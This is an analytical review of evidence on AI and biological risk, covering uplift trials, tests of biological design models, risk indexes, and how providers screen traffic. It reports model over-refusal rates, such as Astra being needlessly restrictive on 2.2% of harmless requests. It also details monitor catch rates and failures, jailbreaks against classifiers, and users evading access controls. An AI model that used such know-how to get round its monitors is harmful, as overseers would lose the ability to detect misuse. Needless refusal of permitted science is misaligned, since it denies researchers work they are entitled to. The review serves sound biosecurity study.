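Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from novices' lack of manual skill and how much from bad advice. This matters because better models could correct the advice without making anyone more dexterous. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the chat logs and laboratory notebooks of the AI group in Hong and colleagues' study. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that a computer can help with.

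Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly at that stage. But according to the notebooks, many participants were using the wrong materials or the wrong method by their last attempt, and only 29 had a combination that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the physical part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The physical work may therefore have stopped fewer people than the first count suggested.

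The higher figure is an upper estimate, since the people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench. The figures cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether internet-only participants made the same mistakes less often. Still, they weaken the argument that only the need for manual skill protected society from the models of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those errors and handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could show more uplift.

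### Is the evidence of danger thin, or out of date?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues argued that the studies and models available at the time did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They also objected that it was unclear how AI was supposed to increase the risk, which made it hard to decide what to test. Hong and colleagues' main result fits this sceptical view quite well. Zhang and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with it, but nobody in that study had to make anything, so it still takes some judgement to conclude that better answers mean greater danger.

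However, limited evidence of danger does not show that models are safe, because most early studies were too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Peppin and colleagues' conclusion fairly described the evidence in 2024, but it gives little assurance about a model released two years later.

Trials also take so long that people have stopped using the tested models by the time the results come out. Someone who helped run the laboratory trial notes in a post from METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that developers released four new frontier models during the trial. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 12 points higher than o3 on the virology test. It is reasonable to suspect that newer models would help more, but the 2025 trial also gives reason not to assume that laboratory results will improve as much as exam scores.

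Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. A trained biologist can ask better questions, spot bad advice and carry out good advice, and may need only a little help to do something dangerous. The evidence on trained biologists is limited and comes mostly from planning exercises. In a 2026 trial for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic found that biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

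OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) claims that GPT-5's suggestions made a standard DNA procedure 79 times more efficient. If so, a model's ideas can work in real experiments. But this was the company's own demonstration, and it did not compare people with and without AI.

No uplift trial of experts doing laboratory work seems to have been published. METR's post calls for researchers to start piloting such trials now, but warns that experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. Studying novices is still useful because OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 are both about people like them. Hong and colleagues' trial is much less informative about the higher levels, Critical and CB-2.

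Some biosecurity researchers also think that inexperience is a weaker barrier than the trial suggests. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that people can learn manual techniques in days or weeks, but need years to develop the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which surprised Hong and colleagues. But fewer than one in five managed either of the harder core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and simplified work. An attacker would also have to find the materials and equipment, though a determined one might persist for longer than eight weeks.

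Automation could eventually do some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People built and stocked the laboratory, and sometimes had to fix it. Turner points out that its creators did not measure how much it would help a novice.

### Acting on a score before a trial is finished

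A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is enough time to run a benchmark but not a laboratory trial. According to METR's post, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, within the range of about $0.4 million to $2.9 million for the benchmarks it cites. Time and staff were bigger obstacles than money, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year.

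The post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check how well benchmark scores predict real help to people, while companies continue to test each new model with benchmarks. A company could then release a high-scoring model under precautionary safeguards and adjust them when the trial results arrived. This only works if the company can still change the safeguards. With an open-weight model, users may already have copies by the time a trial shows a problem, so the company has to give the benchmark score more weight before release.

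Companies sometimes use small planning trials to fill this gap in the evidence. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. A small trial is a reasonable basis for extra caution, because a wrong result would mainly lead to some unnecessary restrictions, but it is a much weaker basis for concluding that a model is safe.

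The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the developer of Beam, a new AI model, asked twenty novices to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Ten used Beam and ten used an existing model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi group's average would fall from about 6.6 to about 1.

The results can't support the developer's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. The trial compared the two models with each other, not with the internet alone, and almost everyone scored zero on the task, so it couldn't reveal a modest difference. The developer acknowledges that the study was small and its results were not statistically significant. The results do suggest that most novices still find such planning very hard, whichever of the two models they use.

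Even a clear result from a good trial wouldn't show how much the danger had grown. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the laboratory results. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists' median was 40%, and the superforecasters came closest with 16%. The groups were small, but their errors suggest that knowing the biology well doesn't make it easy to judge how much a model will help a beginner.

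After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, including laboratory accidents, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters then put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7%, more than double their original estimate.

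## How can specialised biological models be tested for danger?

Evaluators can test a chatbot's knowledge of virology by asking it questions. They can't test most specialised biological models this way, because these models take in a DNA or protein sequence and return another sequence, a three-dimensional structure or a number. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, published in 2025 by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, observed that researchers had designed most AI evaluations for language models and would need other methods for biological ones. At the time, no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

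Uplift trials with novices don't suit these models well either. A novice would hardly know how to use a protein model, and the main worry, as Sandbrink described it in 2023, is that these tools could help skilled people do more harm.

### Scoring predictions and designs

The right test depends on whether a model predicts or designs. A predictive model might estimate how a small change to a protein affects its function. Testers can compare these estimates with existing laboratory measurements, commonly by having the model rank a set of altered proteins and calculating how closely its order matches the measured one. A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The biosecurity evaluation of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, used ProteinGym, an existing benchmark for comparing protein models.

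Such a test is cheap, safe and repeatable by other groups, but its result may not hold for proteins outside the test. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that large biological models still generalise poorly, especially when predicting how mutations affect viruses or when given cases unlike their training data. A model's average score over many proteins can therefore hide either poor performance on viruses or a particular strength.

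Small specialised models may need testing as much as large ones. Teran cites a 2025 comparison in which general DNA models did worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity, although fine-tuning might close the gap.

A model that designs new sequences is harder to score because nobody has measured the new proteins it proposes. Testers can use a second model to predict whether a design will work, but both models probably learned from much the same public data. They may therefore make the same mistakes, particularly on designs unlike anything in nature. Someone has to make and test a design to find out whether it works.

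### What happens in the laboratory

Laboratory tests sometimes show that promising designs fail. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which AI-designed versions of proteins of concern got past the software that screens DNA orders. The software could be patched, and when researchers tested designs of this kind in the laboratory, the proteins weren't active enough. A computer-only evaluation would have correctly found that the model's designs could evade screening, but would have wrongly counted the proteins as successes.

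The best-known success involves bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete bacteriophage genomes modelled on a small natural one, then tested them in the laboratory. According to Chan and colleagues, 16 of the designs produced viable phages. No computer score could have established that an AI model can write a whole viral genome that works. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many designs failed, but even a low rate would be compatible with real danger, because a user could still succeed with more work.

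Chan and colleagues say the phages had substantial sequence novelty, but they also cite a later analysis by Black and colleagues, who found that Evo 2 could produce viable phages within a narrow evolutionary range of known ones. Both can be true, since a genome may differ from its nearest relative in many places and still follow a familiar design. The limited novelty is only mildly reassuring, because although a close relative of a harmless phage is probably harmless, a close relative of a dangerous virus might be dangerous too.

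There is also a large gap between these phages and a threat to people. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers confirmed that it worked. They treat five achievements as separate: predicting a protein's shape, improving a protein, writing a genome, producing a living organism and producing a dangerous one. A dangerous organism would probably need several harmful traits at once, and evidence that a model can manage one of the earlier achievements is weak evidence that it can manage the last.

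### When the test is itself a hazard

The most convincing test of whether a model can design a dangerous agent would be to build what it designs. But if the model were as capable as feared, the test would create the hazard it was meant to prevent, and even a well-run laboratory can have an accident. The 2026 US policy on dangerous research would also bar federal funding for such an experiment.

The US government has asked researchers to develop "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which substitute a harmless task for a dangerous one. Pannu and colleagues say an ideal proxy would measure the worrying capability accurately with little risk of an accident. Bacteriophages are an obvious candidate for such tests. A tester could ask a model to improve an ordinary property of a harmless organism, have a laboratory check the result, and infer how well the model could improve a similar property of a pathogen.

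The weak part of proxy testing is inferring a model's ability at the dangerous task from its performance on a harmless one. A proxy has to resemble the dangerous task closely enough to be informative, but a closer resemblance makes it less safe. A model may also have been trained on far more data about the harmless organism than the dangerous one. Evo 2's training data included bacteriophages but not the viruses that infect people, so its success with phages probably overstates what it could do with human viruses. The same test would understate the ability of a model trained mainly on human viruses.

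Testing on a computer avoids accidents but can still spread hazardous information. A detailed test describes what a dangerous success would look like, and its results show which model comes closest. Measurements collected to test a model could also help someone train one. Pannu and colleagues raise a related concern, that rapidly generating data on harmful traits could help train new models.

Some companies have withheld the content of their biosecurity evaluations on these grounds. Pannu and colleagues suggest a private, secure system for developers to share evaluations with each other and their governments. More experts could then examine a test without it becoming public. The public, and academic developers outside the system, would still have to take the results on trust.

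### Deciding which capabilities matter

Testing a model for danger requires first defining what counts as dangerous. Pannu and colleagues started from the categories that US policy used in 2024 to oversee risky laboratory work, and asked what an AI model would have to do to contribute to each. The policy had two tiers. The first contained nine kinds of experimental outcome that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful or harder to counter. The second contained four that concerned pathogens with pandemic potential. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to begin with these four, because an agent that spreads from person to person can do far more damage than one that doesn't.

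Pannu and colleagues deliberately list AI capabilities rather than pathogens. A list of named organisms is easy to apply, but it becomes outdated, and biologists increasingly work with parts of organisms, which such a list covers poorly. A model might also help to make something that is on no list. When the paper appeared, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the capabilities it gave as examples, so most of the list was a forecast of what to watch for.

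The list produces no score. Pannu and colleagues call its entries generic and say evaluators would still have to turn each capability into a concrete test for each type of model, decide in advance what result would be unacceptable, and specify a response to that result, such as restricting access. Experts can probably agree on how to measure a prediction, but it is much harder to agree on how good the prediction must be before a developer should withhold the model.

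Little seems to have changed on that point. Several experts told Teran in 2026 that the field had concentrated on producing evaluations without first deciding how much risk is tolerable. If a model scores 0.6 on a test of viral mutations, a regulator who hasn't decided whether to act at 0.5 or at 0.8 won't know what to do.

### The Global Risk Index

The most systematic attempt to rate existing tools is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes its six-step method. The team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and searched for examples. It found 1,131 tools, slightly more than the 1,107 that Chan and colleagues report, and narrowed them to 57 of the most advanced. It then mapped where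 and when these had appeared, assessed each one, and combined the assessments into a composite score.

The score has two main ingredients. One is how far the tool's capabilities would be useful for misuse, which the team graded on a scale from "very low" to "critical". The other is the tool's maturity and availability, meaning roughly whether it is ready to use and who can get it. The composite leads to one of three recommendations:

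| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| The rest | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

These shares apply only to the 57 finalists. The team chose them because they were advanced, so the 23% that call for action can't be generalised to all biological AI tools. Hanke and colleagues, citing the same project, say that most biological models pose no substantial risk.

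Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open-source. Across the 57 finalists, the team found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easily people could get it. Developers did not seem to be holding back the riskier tools, although the sample is too small to rule out a weak tendency to do so. Most of the finalists were less than 18 months old at the time of the research, so a list like this quickly becomes outdated.

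Much of the rating is expert judgement. People chose the categories and the finalists, graded each capability, and decided how much availability should count. Any single score also loses information. A powerful tool that only vetted users can reach might score about the same as a mediocre tool that anyone can download, though a government would want to respond to them differently. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, for example by running them, and it is better suited to that than to measuring danger.

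Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that outsiders can't easily check the grades because the index doesn't name the finalists. Publishing a ranked list of the tools most useful for misuse could weaken biosecurity. But without the names, a developer whose tool is rated Red may not learn of it from the index, and other scientists can't dispute the rating.

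### RAND's planned observatory and calculator

RAND accepts that assessments such as the index are mostly static. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor project meant to keep the ratings up to date. Automated searches would look for new tools, a language model trained for the field would do a first screening from their technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones that seemed important. A public website would carry summaries, and trusted government users would see the detailed assessments.

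The project also includes a risk-scoring tool for developers, the RIO calculator. A developer would enter the model's characteristics and planned method of release, and would get back a risk estimate and suggested voluntary safeguards. This could help a small university group without a biosecurity specialist. It could also show how a different choice, such as managed access instead of open release, would change the estimate.

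RAND has described plans for the calculator but no results, and says it will not work as a safety certificate. Its estimates can only be as accurate as the developer's answers, and a developer may not know what its model can do. RAND wants the estimates to be calibrated, but that requires known outcomes to compare them with. Weather forecasters can check how often it rained on the days they gave a 30% chance of rain, but nobody has a comparable record of biological models that did or did not lead to harm. For now, the estimates would have to be calibrated against expert opinion.

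### Reviewing a model before training

Hanke and colleagues think the best time to assess a model is before it exists. Developers build many biological models for a single purpose, which they know from the start, whereas a chatbot can develop hazardous abilities that nobody intended. A review at the funding stage could lead developers to change the plan or the training data while that is still easy, and it requires no dangerous experiments.

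Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing a project if its developer could reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or if the training data fell into levels 1 to 4 of the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels. Reviewers would assess risks and benefits separately, combine the two assessments, and recommend proportionate safeguards. Hanke and colleagues give no formula for combining them, and they acknowledge that risk assessments are subjective. They expect only a small fraction of models to need a review, and would start with a voluntary scheme.

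The approach suits narrow models much better than broad ones. The developer of a general DNA model can't list everything it will be able to do, so a review based on intentions could miss the most important capability. A scientist can also be wrong about whether a project will succeed. For broad models, the review would supplement tests of the finished product, not replace them. The Global Risk Index project has recommended that funders also use its rubrics in advance, but its team wrote them for finished tools, and Hanke and colleagues say nobody has yet explored how well they work before a tool is finished.

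### How rarely developers test

Very few developers of biological models report doing any of this. Epoch AI checked 1,196 models for three practices. A risk assessment is a formal review before release, such as a consultation with biosecurity experts. A risk-related evaluation tests whether the model can perform a worrying task. A safeguard is a measure to reduce harm, such as limiting who can use the model. The survey included leading chatbots, which raise the totals considerably. The model counts below are approximate because they are calculated from Epoch AI's percentages.

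| Practice | Share of all models | Number of models | Of these, not frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-related evaluation | 2.3% | 28 | 9 |
| Risk assessment | 2.5% | 30 | 12 |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% | 38 | 17 |

About 95% of the frontier language models had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Fewer than 1% of the other models had a reported evaluation; Evo 2 was one that did.

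Biological models also tend to have different safeguards from frontier language models, which nearly always have filters that run during use. Of the roughly 17 biological models with any safeguard, only about one had such a filter. Around 11 relied on safety techniques applied after training and six on leaving out certain training data. Epoch AI did not judge whether any of these measures worked.

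These figures may be somewhat too low. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the data from published papers, and a developer may have tested a model without reporting the test. Staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard by hand, which should have removed false positives but would not have found safeguards that the language models missed. Still, such errors would have to be very large to close the gap between 95% and 1.4%.

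Some biological models, such as one for designing industrial enzymes, may not need a biosecurity evaluation, so a low rate of testing isn't alarming in itself. Knowing how many of the riskiest tools have safeguards would be more useful. Outsiders can't work that out, because the Global Risk Index doesn't name its Red tools and Epoch AI removes safeguard information from the public version of its database. Researchers with a legitimate interest can request that information from Epoch AI.

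The gap between the two groups is partly due to resources, since universities produce most biological models and can seldom spend as much on testing as the leading AI companies. Hanke and colleagues add that both academic and commercial developers are under pressure to publish quickly, and that many models appear without peer review, in which reviewers might have raised security concerns. No binding rule or common standard requires developers of biological models to reduce the risk of misuse.

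### Fine-tuned versions

A test result applies only to the version of the model tested. If the developer releases the parameters, other people can change the model's abilities by fine-tuning it, and the original score is then a poor guide to what it can do. For instance, Evo 2's low scores on human viruses were no longer a reliable guide to its abilities after researchers fine-tuned it on viral data.

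Even without new data, a model can be used for the opposite of the purpose its developers tested. Chan and colleagues recall how scientists repurposed a drug-discovery model within hours to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. The work was computational, so it doesn't show how many of the molecules anyone could make or how toxic they would be. But the model would have scored well on an evaluation of how well it avoided toxicity in drug design, because of the same knowledge that made the misuse possible.

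A developer could fine-tune its own model on sensitive data before release and test the result, which would give a better idea of the worst case. But this would also create a more hazardous model that the developer would have to protect or destroy, and the test would cover only the kinds of fine-tuning the developer had thought of. For open-weight models, it may be more realistic to assume that users can restore abilities the developer removed, and to decide whether to release the model on that basis.

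### Agents that combine tools

Testing one tool at a time also misses what happens when an AI agent uses several. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, focuses on tools that help with biological design or experimental planning, especially when agents use them. One tool might propose a protein, a second predict its structure and a third estimate its stability. Each may look unremarkable when tested alone. Experts could already combine such tools by hand, but an agent can combine them for someone who doesn't know how to run any of them.

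In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience says he expects people to send biological questions to agents that run a set of narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Teran reports that general coding agents can already operate biological tools from high-level instructions. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to vetted partners, along with software that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

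Nobody could test every combination of tools. Fifty tools can form 1,225 different pairs and 19,600 groups of three, even ignoring the order in which an agent uses them. Testers can instead give the whole system a realistic task and score the outcome, as ABC-Bench does for a few tasks. This detects abilities that no single part has, as well as failures that occur because agents still make many errors and those errors carry over from one tool to the next.

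According to Chan and colleagues, an agent system, which adds software around a model, can provide help that the model alone would have restricted, so a reassuring test of the model may not apply to the agent. Teran noticed AI companies slowing the integration of their models with outside biological tools, and some experts described caution about it. The difference between model and agent may be one reason for that caution. The companies' safeguards also often block harmless research.

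The developer of an open-weight protein tool can't repeat its evaluation for every agent that might use the tool, and usually won't know which agents do. The company that runs the agent can test the two together, and can also see what people ask the agent to do with the tool.

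## What can a model provider learn from how its models are used?

A company that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers receives every message users send to the model. Unlike test scores, these messages are evidence of what users are doing. Nearly all of them are harmless and many are confidential, so companies rely on software to pick out the few conversations a person will read.

### From a message to a decision

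In July 2025, OpenAI described how it screened for hazardous biology in ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web, run code and operate other software. A classifier first checked whether an exchange was about biology. If it was, a slower AI model classified the answer as help with weapons work that has hardly any legitimate use, practical help with risky dual-use biology, or general science. The system could then block the answer before the user saw it. OpenAI ran these checks on all the agent's traffic, including the instructions the agent sent to outside tools.

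For some higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also uses classifiers to monitor numerical patterns inside the model as it writes. If a pattern suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the model pauses until another check confirms or dismisses the suspicion.

Checks made during a conversation have to be fast, but a company can later run slower, more thorough ones on stored conversations. Anthropic once planned to use this kind of review to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it said it had given the work less priority because the results weren't actionable enough. Stored conversations are still useful for investigating a particular user, and the cases Anthropic published in September draw heavily on what people had written to Claude.

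Reviewers can also connect conversations that took place weeks apart. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes monitoring for repeated attempts to gather sensitive information, even when no single message would trigger a filter. It warns that companies find it hard to define a suspicious pattern without invading users' privacy or flagging ordinary research. It's also hard to attribute a pattern to one person. Someone may use several accounts, which OpenAI says it tries to detect, or an account may serve many people, as the reseller's account in Anthropic's report did.

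OpenAI leaves the most serious decisions to people. Experts on biological threats review suspicious accounts, and the company may ban a user or, in extreme cases, notify the police. For a user it considers high-risk, it can also take the milder step of switching Astra to a stricter setting that refuses a wider range of dual-use questions.

OpenAI tested its enforcement process on two days of messages from red-teamers who were trying to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT agent. Every active red-teamer was queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This was a good result, but the test was fairly easy because the red-teamers were deliberately seeking forbidden answers and had no research of their own to do. A scientist whose questions are individually reasonable would be much harder to spot.

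### Why sustained use matters

OpenAI and outside biosecurity experts mapped the steps by which someone might turn a known virus into a weapon, and asked where an AI model would help. They concluded that a person would have to keep probing and using the model for weeks or months to cause harm. Anthropic similarly assumes that people without expertise would need dozens of answers, probably over weeks if not months.

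If this is right, one dangerous answer matters less than a long series of them. OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer of Astra's defences, because an attacker would probably need repeated help with problems specific to the project. A long project also gives the provider more opportunities to notice it. Suppose a monitor catches 84% of harmful exchanges, and its errors are independent. The chance that it misses three such exchanges in a row is:

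0.16^3 ≈ 0.004

That is about one in 250. But the errors wouldn't be independent, because one user's questions tend to be similar, and whatever caused the first miss could cause the next. A virologist who uses a model every day also creates many chances for a false alarm.

OpenAI checked every exchange with ChatGPT Agent and described blocking harmful content as the main focus of its safeguards, with bans as a further layer. Its reasoning about sustained use mostly explains why it thought an imperfect filter could be good enough. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, therefore overstates the change by praising OpenAI for looking for patterns of prolonged use instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question.

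The assumption comes from expert judgement, since there are hardly any real cases to learn from. One of Anthropic's cases, in which a researcher planned work with Claude for weeks, fits it well. But Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It considers this less likely, and says it would be less confident in its safeguards if short interactions turned out to help a lot.

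Better models could also shorten the pattern of use that a provider has to detect. Two virologists from SecureBio, who spent about ten hours testing ChatGPT agent, found that they could combine background research, experimental design and practical advice in one request more effectively than with earlier models. If an agent can do in an afternoon what once took a month of questions, the provider will have less time to notice the work and fewer messages to connect.

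OpenAI considered the risk that a user might piece together harmful knowledge from separate, harmless-looking sessions. It rated the risk as low and cited a trial in which people without biology backgrounds took two quizzes, one with ChatGPT agent and one with other resources such as search engines. On one topic, the average score was 51% with the agent and 45% without it. On the other, the averages were 37% with it and 38% without it. But each quiz lasted an hour, and OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what somebody could assemble over the weeks or months that OpenAI's analysis describes.

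### How often the filters are wrong

OpenAI published error rates for both of the automatic checks on ChatGPT agent:

| Check | What it had to find | Share it caught | Share of its flags that were correct | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% | Resembled ordinary traffic |
| Second-stage monitor | Risky dual-use help or weapons content | 83.8% | 64.7% | Deliberately difficult examples |

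About a quarter of the topic classifier's flags were wrong, but these errors do little harm because a flag only sends the exchange to the second-stage monitor. More than a third of that monitor's flags were also wrong, and those can block answers to legitimate researchers. OpenAI accepted this error rate to catch more of the dangerous exchanges.

The monitor would probably do better on everyday conversations, because its test included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline cases that biologists had to label by hand. The false positive rate also can't be calculated from these results without knowing how many harmless examples the test contained, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary biologist should expect a wrongly blocked answer. OpenAI says the equivalent monitor for Astra performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

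A model may also refuse before any filter intervenes. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests and 97.0% of the dual-use ones. It was needlessly restrictive with 2.2% of harmless requests, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.3% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's rate, a scientist who asked 50 harmless questions a day would get about one needlessly restrictive answer a day. The rate in real use could be quite different, because some test prompts were synthetic or came from red-teamers.

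### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published evidence that people may have used its platform for work relevant to biological weapons. To its knowledge, it was the first private company to do so. In all five cases it described, users had bypassed controls meant to block access from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

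| Case | What raised concern | What Anthropic knew about affiliation | What the filters did | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for work at a military institute | A blocked request for help with a grant application, and the planned location of the work | Apparently civilian researchers; the work would take place at a military research institute | Blocked all the requests linked to the application | Banned the accounts; worked with partners to shut down the networks behind them; informed authorities and affected AI companies |
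| Weeks of research planning | Work on a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, from an account that hid its origin | A credible research setting | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Banned the user |
| Grant written in an hour | Dual-use virus research through a disguised account linked to others that Anthropic had banned | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | Let the work through | Banned the account |
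| Drug-design project | Software that could design harmful molecules as well as medicines | A state-supported research programme | Let most of the work through | Banned the account for evading regional limits |
| Vague progress reports | Instructions to keep the identity of some biological materials unclear | A national public research programme | Let most of the work through | Banned the account for evading regional limits |

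The grant for work at a military institute is the clearest example of how one message can lead to an investigation. The filter had already blocked the requests, but staff looked further because of the combination of subject and institution. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists, and they had links to both civilian and military institutions.

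The platform's operator returned within days of the account bans and adapted the service to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' models. Claude later helped edit documents from the same research effort, and Anthropic inferred from this that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. A ban can therefore interrupt a project but leave the provider seeing less of it afterwards, because the most sensitive questions may go to other companies' models.

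This is also the only one of the five cases in which Anthropic explained exactly what set off the investigation. In the other four, it described what it found worrying about the user, which may not be what first caught its attention. Outsiders can't tell from the cases whether filters, account checks or searches by investigators work best at finding this kind of research.

Much of what Anthropic knew about users' affiliations came from their own documents. Grant applications named or described the places where the work would happen, and progress reports mentioned the programme funding it. Sign-up details would have been much less informative, since several of the accounts had disguised origins. A provider can therefore learn much more about users' institutions when they share such documents than when they only ask technical questions.

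The filters' mixed record was partly intentional. Anthropic had built them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but the drug-design project and the vague progress reports involved experts working on new molecules that might become medicines. A filter strict enough to stop both projects would also have stopped much ordinary drug research.

The regional rules made Anthropic's decisions easier because it could close the accounts of users who were not allowed to have them without first deciding whether their research was hostile. The decision would have been harder if a scientist in a permitted country had done the same work under her own name, and none of the five cases shows how Anthropic would have handled that. The cases also do not show that such work is more common in the restricted regions, because Anthropic chose them as illustrations and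 one of its searches looked specifically at institutions linked to states it considers adversarial.

### What the conversations did not settle

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times about the grant for work at a military institute. He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing this kind of research. Anthropic said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude. In its view, they showed that states of concern have significant dual-use research under way and that people involved in it regularly get round Anthropic's access controls.

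Some outside experts went further. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense now at the Council on Strategic Risks, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. That assumes a hostile purpose, which Anthropic said it couldn't establish. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Both had reviewed the report before publication, so their comments are informed, but that doesn't mean they checked the logs behind it.

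Others doubted the claims altogether. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic keeps saying things "that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking questions. Combs also mentions accusations that AI companies stir up panic to show how powerful their models are.

The complaint about verification is fair, because Anthropic holds the logs, chose the cases and removed the details that would let anyone else investigate them. It had a good reason to leave out the names, since publishing them could harm innocent scientists. It also told authorities and affected AI companies about the grant for work at a military institute, so a few outsiders may be able to check parts of that case. Everyone else has to trust a company that sells the models and runs the access schemes it recommends.

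David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that scientists have not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. He still thinks scientists and policymakers are unprepared for the threats.

### Trusted access

Anthropic concluded from the five cases that filters can't be the only safeguard for advanced biological capabilities, because they can't reliably detect an expert user's intent. It wants providers to offer the most sensitive capabilities only through trusted access schemes. Weber made a similar recommendation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such schemes, according to The Irish Times.

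Trusted access is usually described as a safeguard, but it also informs the provider, because applicants have to disclose things that an ordinary account doesn't reveal. OpenAI said its planned scheme for ChatGPT agent would consider an applicant's biosafety and security arrangements and the intended use. These facts help staff interpret later messages. A question about a dangerous virus is unremarkable from an approved vaccine group, and a sudden change of subject is easier to notice when the provider knows what the group said it would do. Identity checks by cloud providers would offer a similar benefit, but those providers would have no conversations to compare with what they learned from the checks.

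How much the provider continues to learn about approved users depends on the scheme's design. OpenAI continues to monitor members of its current scheme, Trusted Access to Biology Research, and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Anthropic's scheme exempts approved users from its real-time filters. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had one, not counting US government users with security clearances. The filters no longer produce alerts about exempt users, so the initial vetting has to be more reliable.

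Anthropic has tightened that vetting. Since November 2025 it has given exemptions at large organisations only to individual employees who can show they need them. It has also added criteria for judging whether an organisation's activities could substantially increase the risk of harm. Approved accounts are valuable to thieves, so Anthropic pays specialist firms to search for leaked access keys, especially those of exempt organisations.

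Vetting can establish who someone is much more easily than what they intend. The people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and real institutions or public programmes appear to have backed their projects. Someone checking only professional credentials might have approved them. A stricter scheme could exclude military institutes or whole countries, but that would involve a political judgement about institutions and would turn away many people doing ordinary civilian science.

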